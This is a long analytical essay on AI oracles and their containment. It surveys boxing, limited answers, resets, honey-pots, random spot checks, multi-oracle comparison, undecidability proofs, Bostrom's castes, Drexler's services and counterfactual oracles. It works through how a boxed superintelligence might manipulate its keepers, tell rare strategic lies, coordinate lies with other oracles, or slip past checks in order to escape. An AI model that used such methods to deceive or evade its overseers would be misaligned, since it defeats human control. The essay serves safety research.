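The 2012 paper assumes that the oracle runs on one physical substrate, such as a single computer in a known place, so its keepers can surround it and switch all of it off. It also assumes that they can reset the oracle to an earlier state, and that its background knowledge sits in a store it can read but not alter. The keepers therefore know what they have told it, and it cannot leave notes for itself in the store.

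The oracle would need a large store of knowledge. With only metallurgy, it could calculate the stress in a bulldozer blade, but to suggest a safer cab it would need information about how drivers behave when tired or in a hurry. Much of that information would also apply to the people guarding the oracle.

Even the oracle's official job is hard to define. Builders would like to tell it to answer accurately, but a completely accurate answer can be too long to read. If the engineers ask whether a new blade will save money, such an answer would give a probability for every combination of steel prices, fuel prices and wages. "Probably" is easy to read but leaves out nearly all of that information. A useful answer lies somewhere in between, so the machine has to decide what to omit. Yudkowsky had raised the same difficulty about Karnofsky's tool.

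The authors also advise keepers to ask narrow questions, with answers they can check and consequences they can undo. "What load will crack this weld?" meets all three conditions, because the engineers can load a sample until it breaks, and they lose only one weld if the answer is wrong. "How should we reorganise the company?" meets none of them. The authors also warn against long, undirected conversations, which give the machine many chances to learn what persuades its keeper. Some gatekeepers in the box experiments had given in during such conversations.

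This advice is sensible, but it rules out much of what people want from an oracle. For example, it rules out designing a microbe to eat oil spills, because nobody could recall the microbe once it was in the sea. Human experts could have answered many of the questions that meet all the conditions, only more slowly. The main exceptions are problems whose solutions are much easier to check than to find, such as splitting a very large number into its prime factors. Anyone can check the answer by multiplying the factors, so an oracle could be valuable for such problems even if nobody trusted it.

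### Walls, short answers and false worlds

Capability control covers methods that limit what an AI can do, know or say. The simplest are physical. Armstrong describes an oracle inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, buried in a concrete bunker and surrounded by explosives that a keeper could set off. He prefers simple precautions to clever ones. An oracle with only a blinking light might conceivably hack an advanced electronic lock, but without limbs it couldn't break down a wall. People understand these methods well, but they don't restrict the oracle's answers or stop a keeper from deciding to let it out.

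Keepers could therefore limit the answers too, for example to "yes", "no" and "undetermined". Armstrong expects this to slow a social engineering attack considerably. A choice among three answers carries at most about 1.6 bits of information, where one bit is a yes-or-no choice. English text carries very roughly one bit per letter, so the oracle would need about a thousand of these answers to convey as much as one of the 294-word replies that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. If the oracle could state probabilities to three significant figures, each answer could carry about ten bits, but the keepers might need fewer follow-up questions.

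But an oracle can steer people with very few bits. If the bulldozer firm asks twenty yes-or-no questions while designing a vehicle and follows every answer, the oracle has in effect chosen one design from about a million, even if no answer contains a hidden message or an argument. Later researchers developed formal versions of limited output, in which people judge every permitted answer safe beforehand.

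Resetting the oracle after each run blocks some long-term plans, because the machine cannot remember the first step when it reaches the second. But an engineer who includes yesterday's answer in today's question gives the oracle that information back. The oracle also starts each run in the same state, so it might work out what it would have said the day before. Resetting also erases anything the oracle has learned from being corrected, unless its keepers add the correction to its background knowledge.

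Another method is to run the oracle inside several nested virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. An oracle that broke out of one would find itself in another and might not know which level was real. Armstrong thinks this could help if the oracle is a highly technical system that receives highly technical questions. A question about stress in a steel plate reveals much less about the outside world than one about next year's election in a named country.

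Armstrong has less hope of keeping the oracle ignorant by limiting what people tell it. Any question contains clues, and a superintelligence would be better than people at finding them. An engineer who sends a soil sample, a budget and a deadline, for example, also reveals something about the climate, the economy and how long the firm is willing to wait. Armstrong describes the problem in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. No general method can calculate it, but a superintelligence would estimate it better than we can, so the keepers could not tell how much information they were giving away.

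### Why a sealed world leaks

The philosopher David Chalmers had at first been more hopeful about simulated worlds. According to *the leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of one of his talks, he thought evolution inside a virtual world was the most plausible and the safest way to create AI far beyond human level. His rules included "no red pills", a reference to the pill that lets characters leave the simulated world in the film *The Matrix*.

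Chalmers was more sceptical in the written version, published in 2010. He argued that a truly leakproof system is impossible, or at least pointless, because people have to observe a system to benefit from it, and observing it lets information out. An AI that could talk to its observers might describe the diseases it would cure if they released it. Even one that could not talk to them might learn human psychology from human texts and then behave, within its own world, in a way that led them to release it.

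Builders who wanted a leakproof system would therefore also have to stop information from getting in. They could not talk to the AI or give it anything people had written, and they would have to avoid design quirks that might reveal its world had a designer. Chalmers doubted that even this would hold a superintelligence that wanted to leave. He still recommended virtual worlds for early, less capable systems, which people could study there more safely than in robot bodies.

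Chalmers's strictest box lets people observe an AI but not consult it. An oracle cannot meet the box's conditions, because it has to receive questions and know enough about people to understand them.

However, his argument doesn't fully support his confidence that a superintelligence would get out. A machine with a perfect model of its keeper's mind could find the most persuasive message available to it, but that message might still not be persuasive enough, especially if the machine can only answer "yes", "no" or "undetermined". The argument is much stronger for an AI that can write at length.

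In *The Singularity*, a later reply to his commentators, Chalmers praised an analysis of leakproofing by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who had traced the issue to the "confinement problem" that Butler Lampson described in 1973. Lampson wanted to stop a program from passing on the data it processed, even through indirect signals such as how heavily it was using the computer. Security engineers can try to close such hidden channels, but an oracle's keepers deliberately open a channel for its answers. Yampolskiy thought people should never release a confined AI, even if they had reason to think it benign. Chalmers was not sure he agreed, because somebody would probably build an unconfined AI eventually, and it would be better if the first one were benign.

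### Giving the oracle safe motives

Motivational control methods shape what an AI is trying to do. Armstrong saw more room for progress in these methods than in boxing, since people probably already know how to build a good box.

Writing explicit rules is the most obvious approach, and Armstrong thought it potentially the most secure if builders could define their terms. The hardest terms to define are space and time. Bostrom's 2005 instruction to answer within five seconds using specified circuits works only if the machine's definitions of "second" and "circuit" match its builders'. Armstrong gives the deliberately trivial example of a machine that is allowed to painlessly kill someone who would die within a microsecond anyway, if some other good comes of it. If that machine could also redefine its units of time, its rule might permit killing almost anyone.

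The rule "stay in the box" is just as hard to spell out. The builders would have to define the machine so that the rule also covered exact copies, slightly altered copies, and separate programs that together did the same work. They would have to let waste heat leave the box but forbid the machine to build a laser and fire it at something outside. If the oracle discovered a new theory of physics in which electrons do not really exist, a rule about electrons might no longer restrict it.

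Builders could instead train the oracle by rewarding behaviour they liked, as developers later did with chat assistants. It might learn what a second is from the ticking of a clock, and follow the spirit of a rule that nobody had managed to write down. But the builders would not know exactly what it had learned, and it might interpret its training differently once it began its real work. Because people give the rewards, the oracle would also learn which responses please them, and so practise social engineering.

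A utility function, a formula that scores possible outcomes, would be easier to inspect than motives learned through training, but much harder to write. Anyone who could write one that provably prevented harm could most likely also build a safe autonomous AI, and would have no need to limit it to answering questions.

Builders could also adjust an imperfect formula, for example by making later rewards count for much less than immediate ones. If a reward lost half its value with every hour of delay, a reward a day away would count for about one seventeen-millionth of the same reward now, so the oracle would have little reason to make long plans. But it might still carry out a quick plan, and an hour could be a long time for a machine that thinks much faster than people. It would also accept almost any damage a day later in return for a slightly higher immediate reward.

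A more unusual adjustment, which Armstrong had described in 2010, makes the machine indifferent to the outcome of one chance event. If the event is whether the explosives around the box will work, the oracle has no reason to disarm them, but it also has no reason to warn its keepers that the detonator has failed. The event can also be whether anyone reads the oracle's answer, so that it has nothing to gain by influencing readers. Armstrong later turned this idea into a precise design. It removes one motive for manipulation, but a bulldozer design written without regard for its readers may still have a fault they don't notice.

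### Catching a dishonest oracle

Some methods are meant to catch an oracle that is already misbehaving. Armstrong proposes that keepers ask only questions that they could eventually answer themselves, wait for the oracle's answers, and then choose some at random to check thoroughly. They choose afterward because an oracle that could tell which questions were tests might answer only those honestly. He writes that checking about a thousand answers would give "a pretty good estimate of its trustworthiness", however many questions the keepers asked.

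If a fraction p of all the answers is wrong, the chance that a thousand random ones are all correct is (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. Keepers who find no errors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.3%. Armstrong is right that this limit hardly depends on the total number of answers. But at that limit, a million answers could include about 3,000 wrong ones. To lower the limit to one in a million, the keepers would have to check about three million answers without finding a mistake.

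An oracle that wanted to escape would need fewer than 3,000 lies. Suppose that ten answers in a million could help it escape, and that it lies only in those ten. A random sample of a thousand answers would include at least one of the lies only about 1% of the time. Each lie would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being checked, which is a weak deterrent if the lie might free the oracle.

The keepers would also have to finish checking before they acted on any answer, or they might discover a lie only after it had worked. The check would miss true but misleading statements. And because it covers only questions that people could answer themselves, it leaves out many of the questions they would most want a superintelligence to answer.

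Keepers could also set traps called "honey-pots" by leaving something the oracle wants, such as extra computing power, in a place it has been ordered not to access. Armstrong thinks these traps are important while the oracle is still being developed but nearly useless once it is superintelligent. He compares them to the apple in the Garden of Eden, which would not have tested Adam and Eve if they had been smarter than God. An oracle that leaves the bait alone may have recognised the trap rather than chosen to obey.

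Finally, keepers could put the same question to several different oracles that cannot communicate. A lie would succeed only if all of them told it. If a question had a hundred plausible false answers and two lying oracles each picked one at random, they would agree 1% of the time. Armstrong expects the method to work best when the oracles have different motives and do not know one another's.

But the oracles might not pick their lies at random. If both wanted to get out, each could settle on the most persuasive lie, much as two people who had arranged to meet in Paris without naming a place might both go to the Eiffel Tower. The check also works badly with short answers. A yes-or-no question has only one false answer, so two oracles that both lie will always agree. Armstrong concluded that checks of this kind were "probably too uncertain to rely on".

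### Hitler, Gandhi and the easier problem

Armstrong argues that oracles are worth working on despite these weaknesses, because a safe oracle is strictly easier to build than a safe autonomous AI. He reasons that libertarians, communists, Kantians and neo-Nazis would disagree about what makes an autonomous AI safe, since each group would want it to have most of their own values. But they would all want a safe oracle to stay in its box and answer accurately.

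He uses the length of the instructions as a rough measure of how much easier the oracle would be. Human values need a very long description, which the oracle's instructions leave out. He therefore suggests that general safe AI is "many orders of magnitude harder", although he adds that readers need not take the argument too literally.

Building a safe oracle can't be harder than building a safe autonomous AI, because anyone who had built the latter could tell it to do nothing except answer questions. But it would be much easier only if the oracle's instructions stayed short when spelled out in full. Armstrong's own examples of copies, waste heat and electrons show how much "stay in the box" leaves unspecified. "Answer accurately" leaves even more unspecified, and some of it depends on values. An oracle asked for the cheapest route for a railway has to decide whether to mention the village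 that the line would destroy, and people with different values might disagree about which villages were worth mentioning.

An instruction also isn't safe just because opponents agree on it. Hitler and Gandhi could both have approved of "obey my commands", which is equally short because it leaves all the values to whoever gives the commands, just as "answer my questions" leaves them to whoever asks. The two men would agree only on what makes an oracle safe for its owner. Each would want his own oracle to answer everything and the other man's to refuse a question about how to start a plague.

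The argument does show that people with opposed aims could share research on keeping an oracle confined and truthful much more easily than research on what an autonomous AI should value. But Armstrong is inconsistent about how much easier the problem is. When he discusses utility functions, he writes that making an oracle friendly is "not much simpler" than making a general AI friendly. The two claims are compatible only if confinement can make an oracle safe enough even though nobody would trust its motives outside the box.

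### Whether containment is undecidable

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, argued that no program could contain a superintelligence. They treat the superintelligence as a program, R, that takes a description of the world, D, as input. They define it as containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever it would harm humans and lets it act otherwise. The strategy needs a checker that always finishes and correctly determines whether R will do harm when given D.

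They use the halting problem, the task of telling whether a program will eventually stop or run forever, to show that such a checker cannot exist. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can do this correctly for every program and input. Anyone with such a method could write a program that applied the method to itself and then did the opposite of what was predicted, running forever if the prediction was that it would stop and stopping otherwise.

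The two problems are connected because, for any program T and input I, someone can write a new program that runs T on I and then, if T finishes, does something harmful. Running T by itself hurts nobody, so the new program does harm exactly when T stops. A checker that could always determine whether the new program does harm could therefore determine whether T stops. That would solve the halting problem, which Turing showed to be impossible.

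The proof is correct, but it concerns a checker that must be right about every possible program, so it does not show that people cannot check a particular one. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with "busy beavers", the tiny programs that write the most symbols before stopping. When they wrote, nobody had proved whether about forty of the five-state programs ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled all the remaining five-state cases with a computer-checked proof, even though the general problem is unsolvable.

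The paper's definition of containment is also stricter than a keeper needs, because it requires the strategy to let every harmless program act. A keeper could use a checker that sometimes gives no verdict, and refuse to run any program it did not approve. The halting problem does not rule out such a checker, though it would block some harmless programs. Physical barriers do not depend on predicting what a program will do. The proof itself relies on isolation, because Alfonseca and colleagues must assume that T has no contact with the outside world to conclude that running T hurts nobody.

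They acknowledge that engineers can verify restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains, but argue that a superintelligence restricted in this way could not help with epidemics or climate change. That may be true, but the theorem doesn't prove this claim about usefulness.

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose building AI only from parts with proven properties and ensuring that it always stops. A neural network with a fixed number of layers does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so it always finishes. In principle, somebody could try every possible input and have a "judge", a program that recognises bad outputs, check each result. But at eight bits per character, there are about 10^96 possible inputs of just forty characters. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a method that needs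 less computation, in which the judge checks each answer as it is produced and replaces any bad one with an acceptable stock reply.

This suits an oracle that answers once and stops. In an earlier version, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), they warn that the guarantee may disappear if the network runs in a loop, as it does in an agent, and propose limiting the number of steps. They also admit that the main difficulty is defining the judge. For the bulldozer firm, the judge would have to detect a dangerous component that the engineers had missed.

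Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that finite machines can still be hard to verify. Checking one fixed, finite system is possible in principle but can take impossibly long. No general method can tell in advance whether a system that rewrites itself will still be safe after the next change. This second problem matters much less for the 2012 oracle if it cannot edit its own code and returns to the same state after every answer, because it then stays the same between the check and the next question.

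Gumbau Mezquita also describes an evolving system that passes every test at each stage and fails on the next input outside the tested range. This construction works only if the test inputs are known in advance. They can't be under Armstrong's method, which selects them at random after the oracle has answered, but such tests still don't show how the oracle will handle a new kind of question later.

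### An argument for oracles despite the weaknesses

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom did not expect any single method to be enough, but keepers could combine many of them. If five protections each failed one time in five, independently of one another, all five would fail at once in only about one case in 3,000. But an oracle that won over the person in charge could get the explosives removed, the limit on its answers lifted and its failed tests ignored. Combining methods therefore helps much more if different people control them.

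Armstrong called the search for ways to control an oracle "a generally discouraging exercise". He thought keepers should always use physical confinement but could not rely on it, and he found the other methods variously insufficient, problematic or "downright dangerous". He attributed this partly to how few people had studied the problem, and for the same reason expected a few good ideas to bring a lot of progress. He still saw "strong grounds" for directing research towards oracles, because keepers have more ways to control a boxed machine and because he considered accuracy and containment simpler problems than general safety. The 2012 paper's abstract is more cautious, concluding only that an oracle "might be safer than unrestricted AI" and remains potentially dangerous.

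This preference for an oracle over a more dangerous machine does not establish that anyone should build either. Armstrong considered whether people should instead put all their effort into preventing general AI. He thought they were unlikely to persuade the world to give up AI research, and that imperfect precautions were still worth having. He wrote that with such precautions, creating superhuman AI might turn out to be "potentially survivable".

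## Oracles as one of four kinds of superintelligence, 2014

The 2012 study examined how people could control an oracle. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) considered whether an oracle was the right machine to build. Chapter 10 sorts possible systems into four "castes". An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to act in the world, possibly in pursuit of very long-range aims. A tool is a system not designed to pursue goals. Bostrom adds in a note that these names are only labels, not analogies to be taken seriously.

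### One disease, four machines

A health ministry might ask an oracle which compound would kill the malaria parasite without harming the patient, and get back a formula and instructions for making it. Chemists could decline to make the compound, regulators could refuse to allow a trial, and doctors could stop prescribing the drug if patients fell ill.

A genie told to produce a treatment would run the laboratories itself and stop when the drug was ready. The ministry's main chance to intervene would be when it worded the command. Bostrom suggests that builders could give the ministry more chances by having the genie describe the likely outcome and ask for confirmation before it starts, or work in stages with a review after each.

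A sovereign with a mandate to improve human health could act without instructions from the ministry. It might develop a drug, wipe out the mosquitoes that carry the parasite, or leave malaria for later because it had found something more urgent. People would set its goals when they designed it. It might consult them afterwards, but it would not have to do as they asked.

With a tool, the ministry's researchers would load a description of the parasite and a database of compounds, run the program and read a ranked list. If they disliked the list, they could change the settings and run it again. This is much like consulting the oracle, but if the oracle is an agent, the researchers also have to worry about what it would do to succeed.

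### What favours an oracle

People can box an oracle more securely than a genie or a sovereign, because an oracle can do its whole job through a text terminal. Bostrom considers a genie that may build things only inside a sealed chamber lined with explosives, but doubts that the chamber would hold a superintelligence with versatile manipulators and materials. Even if it did, he sees little point in using one, because people could ask an oracle for the blueprint, inspect it and build the object themselves, though this would be somewhat slower and less convenient.

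He also expected an oracle's goal to be simpler to specify. His 2005 instruction had given the machine five seconds, but the book suggests a fixed number of computational steps, counted on a particular machine, and a stored snapshot of the internet as the only source of information. Counting steps avoids some of the problems with defining time that Armstrong had described.

A less obvious problem is that an oracle whose goal is to be right as often as possible would benefit from easy questions. It might steer the ministry away from asking which compound will work and towards asking whether a parasite causes malaria. Bostrom's remedy is an oracle whose goal concerns only one question. Its keepers load the question before they start the machine, which shuts down once it has answered. They reset it before loading another question. The oracle then has no reason to influence later questions, though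 it might still benefit from how people react to its current answer.

Like the 2012 study, Bostrom's book notes that keepers could use an oracle they distrusted if its answers, such as mathematical proofs, were easy to check. Bostrom also imagines a mathematics oracle that accepts questions only in a formal language and immediately solves almost any problem that all mathematicians together could solve in a century. He calls this a stepping stone to a more general machine. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, says people might be able to build a related system that safely reports whether a theorem has a proof in set theory, but it identifies no way to use that ability "to save the world".

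Bostrom also suggests showing an untrusted oracle the design of a supposedly safe AI and asking it to describe any serious flaw in twenty words or fewer. Engineers can check any flaw it names, but they learn much less if it reports none, because an oracle whose goals favored building the unsafe design would give the same reply.

The 2012 study had proposed comparing the answers of several oracles. Bostrom adds that the method suits oracles better than the other castes. Honest oracles should give the same answer to a well-chosen question, but two honest genies might take different steps that worked equally well, so a difference between them would not show that either was dishonest. He concedes that several oracles with the same faulty definition of a good answer could all go wrong. If each counted a patient as cured once no parasites remained in the blood, they might all recommend a drug that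 destroys the liver.

### Power for whoever asks

Even an oracle that works perfectly can be misused. A ministry could ask it for a cure for malaria or for a strain that no drug will treat, and the more accurate the oracle is, the more dangerous the second request becomes. Bostrom thinks an oracle could give its operator a decisive advantage over everyone else. Builders could make it accept questions only from a designated authority, but somebody might corrupt or blackmail that authority.

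Designers could also make the oracle refuse to answer whenever it predicts that answering would lead to a catastrophe, roughly defined. This would help against foolish or malicious questions. But the oracle would have to predict what people will do with its answers, and an untrustworthy oracle could use that knowledge to manipulate them.

A sovereign can avoid the operator problem. Its designers could build it to give no person or group special influence and to resist later attempts to change its aims. They could tell it to bring about whatever is fairest, without knowing beforehand what that would be. Bostrom compares this to the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing their place in it. Rival governments might find it easier to agree on such a machine than on who should own an oracle. But if the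 designers made a mistake, the resistance to tampering would also stop anyone from correcting it.

### Castes that can imitate one another

A genie becomes an oracle if its owner only ever commands it to answer questions. The owner of an oracle can also use it in place of a genie, either by asking for step-by-step instructions and following them, or by asking for the source code of a genie and running that code.

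Limiting the oracle to yes-or-no answers does not prevent this. Bostrom describes asking it to think of a program that would be a genie, then asking whether each bit of the code is a zero. A one-megabyte program has eight million bits, so at one question a second the keepers would have all of it in about three months.

The difference between genies and sovereigns is also small. Bostrom wants a genie to follow the intention behind a command, because a superintelligence that took commands literally might kill everyone the first time somebody used it. But a machine that understands intentions so well could usually guess the next command, and he asks what anyone gains by making it wait to be told. Likewise, a sovereign's goal could be to do whatever people would have told a genie to do.

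People could order a genie to stop, but Bostrom argues that this apparent advantage helps only with harmless failures. A genie whose own goal has become finishing its present command will ignore the order or, if it somehow cannot ignore orders, can prevent anyone from giving one.

He concludes that the castes differ in the precautions they allow, not in what they could ultimately achieve. Keepers can confine an oracle and give it modest goals. They might give a genie modest goals but would struggle to confine it, and neither method is much use with a sovereign. Judged on these precautions alone, the oracle is the safest and the sovereign the most dangerous.

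The operator's power complicates that ranking, and so do the machine's goals. A machine that places great value on correct answers, or on having little effect on the world, has different preferences over outcomes than the people who built it. Bostrom thinks careful design could make this difference harmless, but he also thinks it may be unwise to introduce any conflict at all. He suspects that a genie, the obvious compromise between an oracle and a sovereign, combines many of the disadvantages of both. He leaves the question of which caste is safest to further research.

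The claim that an oracle is as capable as a genie is convincing if users are willing to wait and to do whatever the oracle recommends. In practice, the ministry would turn down some plans and spend years testing others. The oracle would then achieve less than a genie, but those refusals and delays are also the main reason to prefer it.

### What a powerful search might find

Karnofsky had argued in 2012 that a tool would not need a box because it would not want anything. Bostrom replies that ordinary software often fails to do what its programmers intended, and that people can survive its failures mainly because it can do so little. The exceptions involve software connected to something powerful. In November 1979, for example, a computer problem led the North American air defence command to mistakenly report a full-scale Soviet attack.

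He grants that a spreadsheet is also safe because it has no ambitions, and asks whether a much more intelligent program could be equally passive. He doubts it because of how such a program would have to work. Programmers can write out the steps only for tasks they understand. For other tasks, they specify what counts as success and let the program search for a solution.

The search may find something that passes the test but is not what anyone wanted. Bostrom's best example comes from experiments in which an evolutionary algorithm, a program that repeatedly varies and selects designs, tested electronic circuits on real hardware. Researchers wanted an oscillator, which produces a regular signal, but did not give the algorithm a capacitor, which they considered indispensable. The algorithm produced a circuit that they thought could not work. The circuit used the tracks on its board as an aerial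 to pick up signals from nearby personal computers, and amplified them.

This program met the researchers' test without any intent to deceive. If a malaria tool returns a plan with a comparable surprise in it, the ministry that follows the plan will get the same result as if the machine had acted directly. Whether someone notices the problem first depends on how well people can understand the plan. Bostrom considers adding a separate program to explain what would happen if people followed the advice. To do this for every kind of advice, that program would have to be another superintelligent oracle, which people would also have to trust.

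The danger may also arise before the program produces an answer. A program running a sophisticated search has to manage it, so it might first plan which areas to explore, what data to gather and how to use its computers. If it scores these plans by their chance of success, a high-scoring plan might begin by acquiring more computers and eliminating people who could interrupt the search. A program that carried out this plan would behave like an agent, even though nobody designed it as one.

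The argument about harmful plans is stronger because it does not depend on what the machine prefers. The argument about work plans relies on the same premise as Yudkowsky's in 2008, that the program chooses among actions in the outside world. Bostrom thinks the program would probably need a picture of the world about as rich as a normal adult's. The oscillator used the room without one, but only because the researchers had tested each circuit in a real room. A search confined to a simulation that contained no computers could not have found that trick.

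Bostrom concludes that if agent-like behaviour may emerge anyway, it is better to build an agent on purpose. Designers could keep its values separate from its beliefs, so that people would know where to look for its goals. This requires a design that stores values in an identifiable place. Elsewhere in the book, he notes that some neural networks store information in forms that do not match human concepts, and that this may be a reason to avoid them. Developers did not avoid them, so an agent built on purpose with today's systems would not offer that advantage either.

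### Goal-directedness and oversight

Katja Grace, who wrote the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 15*, thought the castes mixed up two separate questions. One is how far a machine acts on a set of preferences, as opposed to following rules or reacting to what it receives. The other is how much say people continue to have in what it does. Her scheme gives roughly this arrangement:

| | People keep a say | The machine decides alone |
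|---|---|---|
| **Acts on preferences** | Genie; an oracle that is an agent | Sovereign |
| **Does not act on preferences** | Most tools; an oracle that is a tool | Autonomous tool |

The oracle appears twice because either kind of machine could do its job. The scheme also includes the "autonomous tool", which Bostrom's list leaves out. Grace's example is a program that continually reads scientific papers and writes accurate, engaging science books, without trying to bring about any particular result. An AI that worked in an office and made its own decisions would count as a sovereign, even if it never thought of running the world.

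Grace regarded goal-directedness and oversight as rough substitutes, since either the person or the machine has to keep the work directed at its purpose. People may hardly slow a machine down by checking on it once a day, but they could slow it a great deal if they have to understand every decision about how it uses its resources. Bostrom expected the gains in safety to outweigh such delays easily. Grace was less sure that closely overseen machines could compete with more independent ones, even if avoiding a catastrophe was worth far more than the delay.

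She also doubted that a preview would help as much as it seems to. Like the summaries that Karnofsky and Yudkowsky had argued about, it would have to leave most things out. The machine can also warn people about a bad consequence only if it suspects they might object. If it knows they would object, it can drop the plan without asking, and if it has no idea, it will not mention the problem. A preview therefore helps most when the machine is unsure about the consequences that people would object to.

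### Many services instead of one machine

All this assumes that superintelligence will be a single system with very broad abilities. Drexler, whose faith in confinement and rules Vinge had attacked in 1993, later worked at the same Oxford institute as Bostrom and came to reject that assumption. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expects AI to arrive as a growing collection of services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. Together they could eventually do everything a general superintelligence could, including developing new services.

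Drexler uses machine translation as his model. A translation program might contain more knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology than any person has, because that knowledge helps with difficult texts, and still only turn one text into another. He argues that stronger optimisation makes such a program safer, since anything it does besides translating wastes computing power and lowers its score. This is a good argument about activities that are useless for the task, but it does not cover cases like the oscillator, which scored well because it relied on nearby computers.

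Drexler applies the idea to medicine in response to a paper by the AI researcher Nate Soares, in which a superintelligence told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. He sees no reason to give one machine the whole job. For malaria, one service might model the parasite, another propose compounds and a third plan experiments, while others criticise the proposals. People would still control funding, tests on patients and clinical use, as laws and institutional rules already require for much of this work.

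Some of these services would be oracles, and Drexler proposes a way to score their advice. Suppose one drug would cure 90% of patients but the ministry has only a 10% chance of adopting it, while another would cure 60% and has a 90% chance of adoption. An oracle that scores each drug by the share of patients it expects to be cured gives the better drug 9% and the weaker one 54%. It will recommend the weaker drug, or exaggerate the merits of the better one to make adoption more likely. Drexler would have it score each drug assuming the ministry adopts it. The better drug then scores 90% and the weaker one 60%, and the oracle gains nothing by persuading anyone.

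The supposition has to be made carefully, because an oracle that instead averaged over the cases in which people really would take its advice could improve its score with wording so forbidding that only the best-equipped hospitals went ahead. Drexler also points out that if developers compete for users, the most popular oracles may be those that give appealing advice, whether or not it is good.

He is more optimistic than Bostrom about using oracles to check one another. Collusion is easiest among a few similar machines that share a history and interact repeatedly. Developers can use many different machines, assign some to find faults, and keep each from remembering earlier problems. A deception then fails if even one critic exposes it. If each of ten critics had an independent 30% chance of exposing it, at least one would do so about 97% of the time.

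Bostrom had already argued against replacing general intelligence with specialised software. The economy contains too many kinds of task for people to write a program for each, he argued, and some of the tasks would change before they finished. Software that could learn new tasks by itself would be far more useful, and he thought this required general intelligence. Drexler agrees that the ability to learn new tasks is needed, but not that the software itself must have it. In a talk published as EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he explained that the "comprehensive" in "comprehensive AI services" corresponds to the "general" in "artificial general intelligence". New abilities would come from research and development, as they do now, and agents would be among its products.

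Writers still disagree about whether people would stop at services. In *Book Review* (2019), Scott Alexander asks whether agents might be easier to train, for instance by letting programs compete in simulated worlds, and whether a mind that decides for itself what to look at and read will eventually outperform one that doesn't. He thought that agents' greater effectiveness would create pressure to build them, and several people who read his draft still sided with Bostrom. Drexler answers that speed matters in missile defence and financial trading, but much less in strategy. A system that can make an excellent decision can also offer several excellent options for a person to choose from. He still expects somebody to build agents unless others actively prevent it, and hopes that advanced services will be available by then to contain them.

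*Reframing Superintelligence* left many readers expecting a separate model for each task. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years later, points out that companies soon began instead to train large general models and adapt them to particular jobs. In its invented example, if every task costs a trillion dollars to automate, automation spreads slowly, starting with the most profitable tasks. If a general model costs 999 billion dollars and each adaptation costs one billion, the first task still costs a trillion, but a hundred tasks cost about 1.1 trillion in total instead of 100 trillion.

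The services could still be specialised, since smaller models are cheaper to run. But most would be derived from the same few models and could inherit the same faults. The ten critics would then no longer be independent, and if one missed a flaw in a malaria drug, the other nine might miss it too.

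## Oracles designed to have no motive to manipulate, 2017 to 2020

Most of the methods in the 2012 study try to stop an oracle from acting on bad motives. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) looked for designs in which even an oracle that wanted to escape could gain nothing from its answers.

Armstrong and O'Rourke began with a deliberately pessimistic model. The box is perfect, so the oracle can affect the world only through its answers. But at least one possible answer, labelled e, would eventually lead to the oracle's release, which brings the highest possible reward. Any intelligent oracle will therefore choose e. They reasoned that a design that is safe in this worst case will also be safe in easier ones, though they did not claim that such an answer really exists.

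A designer can make a manipulative answer worthless to the oracle or impossible for it to give. Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed one design of each kind.

### The counterfactual oracle

Switching the oracle off before anyone reads its answer would remove its motive to manipulate readers, because it would receive no reward for anything they did. But it would also have no reason to give a useful answer. The counterfactual oracle avoids this by earning a reward only on the rare occasions when nobody reads what it wrote.

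Suppose the bulldozer firm asks for its profit next year, which we can call F. The oracle writes down a number, o, and a random device decides what happens next. Usually the device shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and the managers then read the number. Occasionally, perhaps one time in a hundred, there is an erasure event, E. The device hides the number from everyone, and an automatic system waits a year, looks up the actual profit and rewards the oracle according to how close it came. The reward is therefore

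R = I_E · S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if the erasure event happens and 0 if it does not, and S is the score for answering o when the true value is F.

An answer that would persuade the managers to release the oracle now earns nothing, because they see it only after the oracle has received a reward of zero. When an answer can earn a reward, the oracle has nobody to persuade. The design works only if the oracle cares about nothing beyond the current episode, the period over which its reward counts.

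The score S must be a proper scoring rule, which is a way of scoring forecasts under which stating one's true expectation gives the best expected score. A common choice is the squared error with a minus sign in front, S = −(F − o)². Write 𝔼 for an expected value, and m for 𝔼(F | E), the profit the oracle expects if nobody reads its answer. The expected score in an erasure event is then

𝔼[−(F − o)² | E] = −Var(F | E) − (m − o)²

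The variance, Var(F | E), measures how widely the profit might vary around m. The oracle can't change it, because nobody reads the answer in an erasure event. Only the last term depends on o, and it is largest, at zero, when o = m. The expected reward for the whole episode is this score multiplied by the probability of an erasure event, so the same answer maximizes both. The oracle therefore does best by answering o = 𝔼(F | E).

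The oracle must have no influence over the random device. Squared-error scores are never above zero, so an oracle that could interfere with the device would prevent erasures and receive zero every time. If the designers added a large bonus to every score, the oracle would try to cause erasures instead. The oracle must also be unable to fool the automatic system that looks up the profit.

Because a machine has to score the answers, people can ask only about things that a machine can measure later. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if people test the treatment after an erasure event, without having seen the oracle's prediction. They also must not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. If the first oracle predicted that they would, its answer would describe what happens after people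 read the second oracle's answer, rather than a world without any oracle's influence.

The oracle is also slow to train. If one answer in a hundred is erased, it needs about 100,000 questions to receive 1,000 scores. The firm also loses each answer that is erased.

### Twenty-six companies

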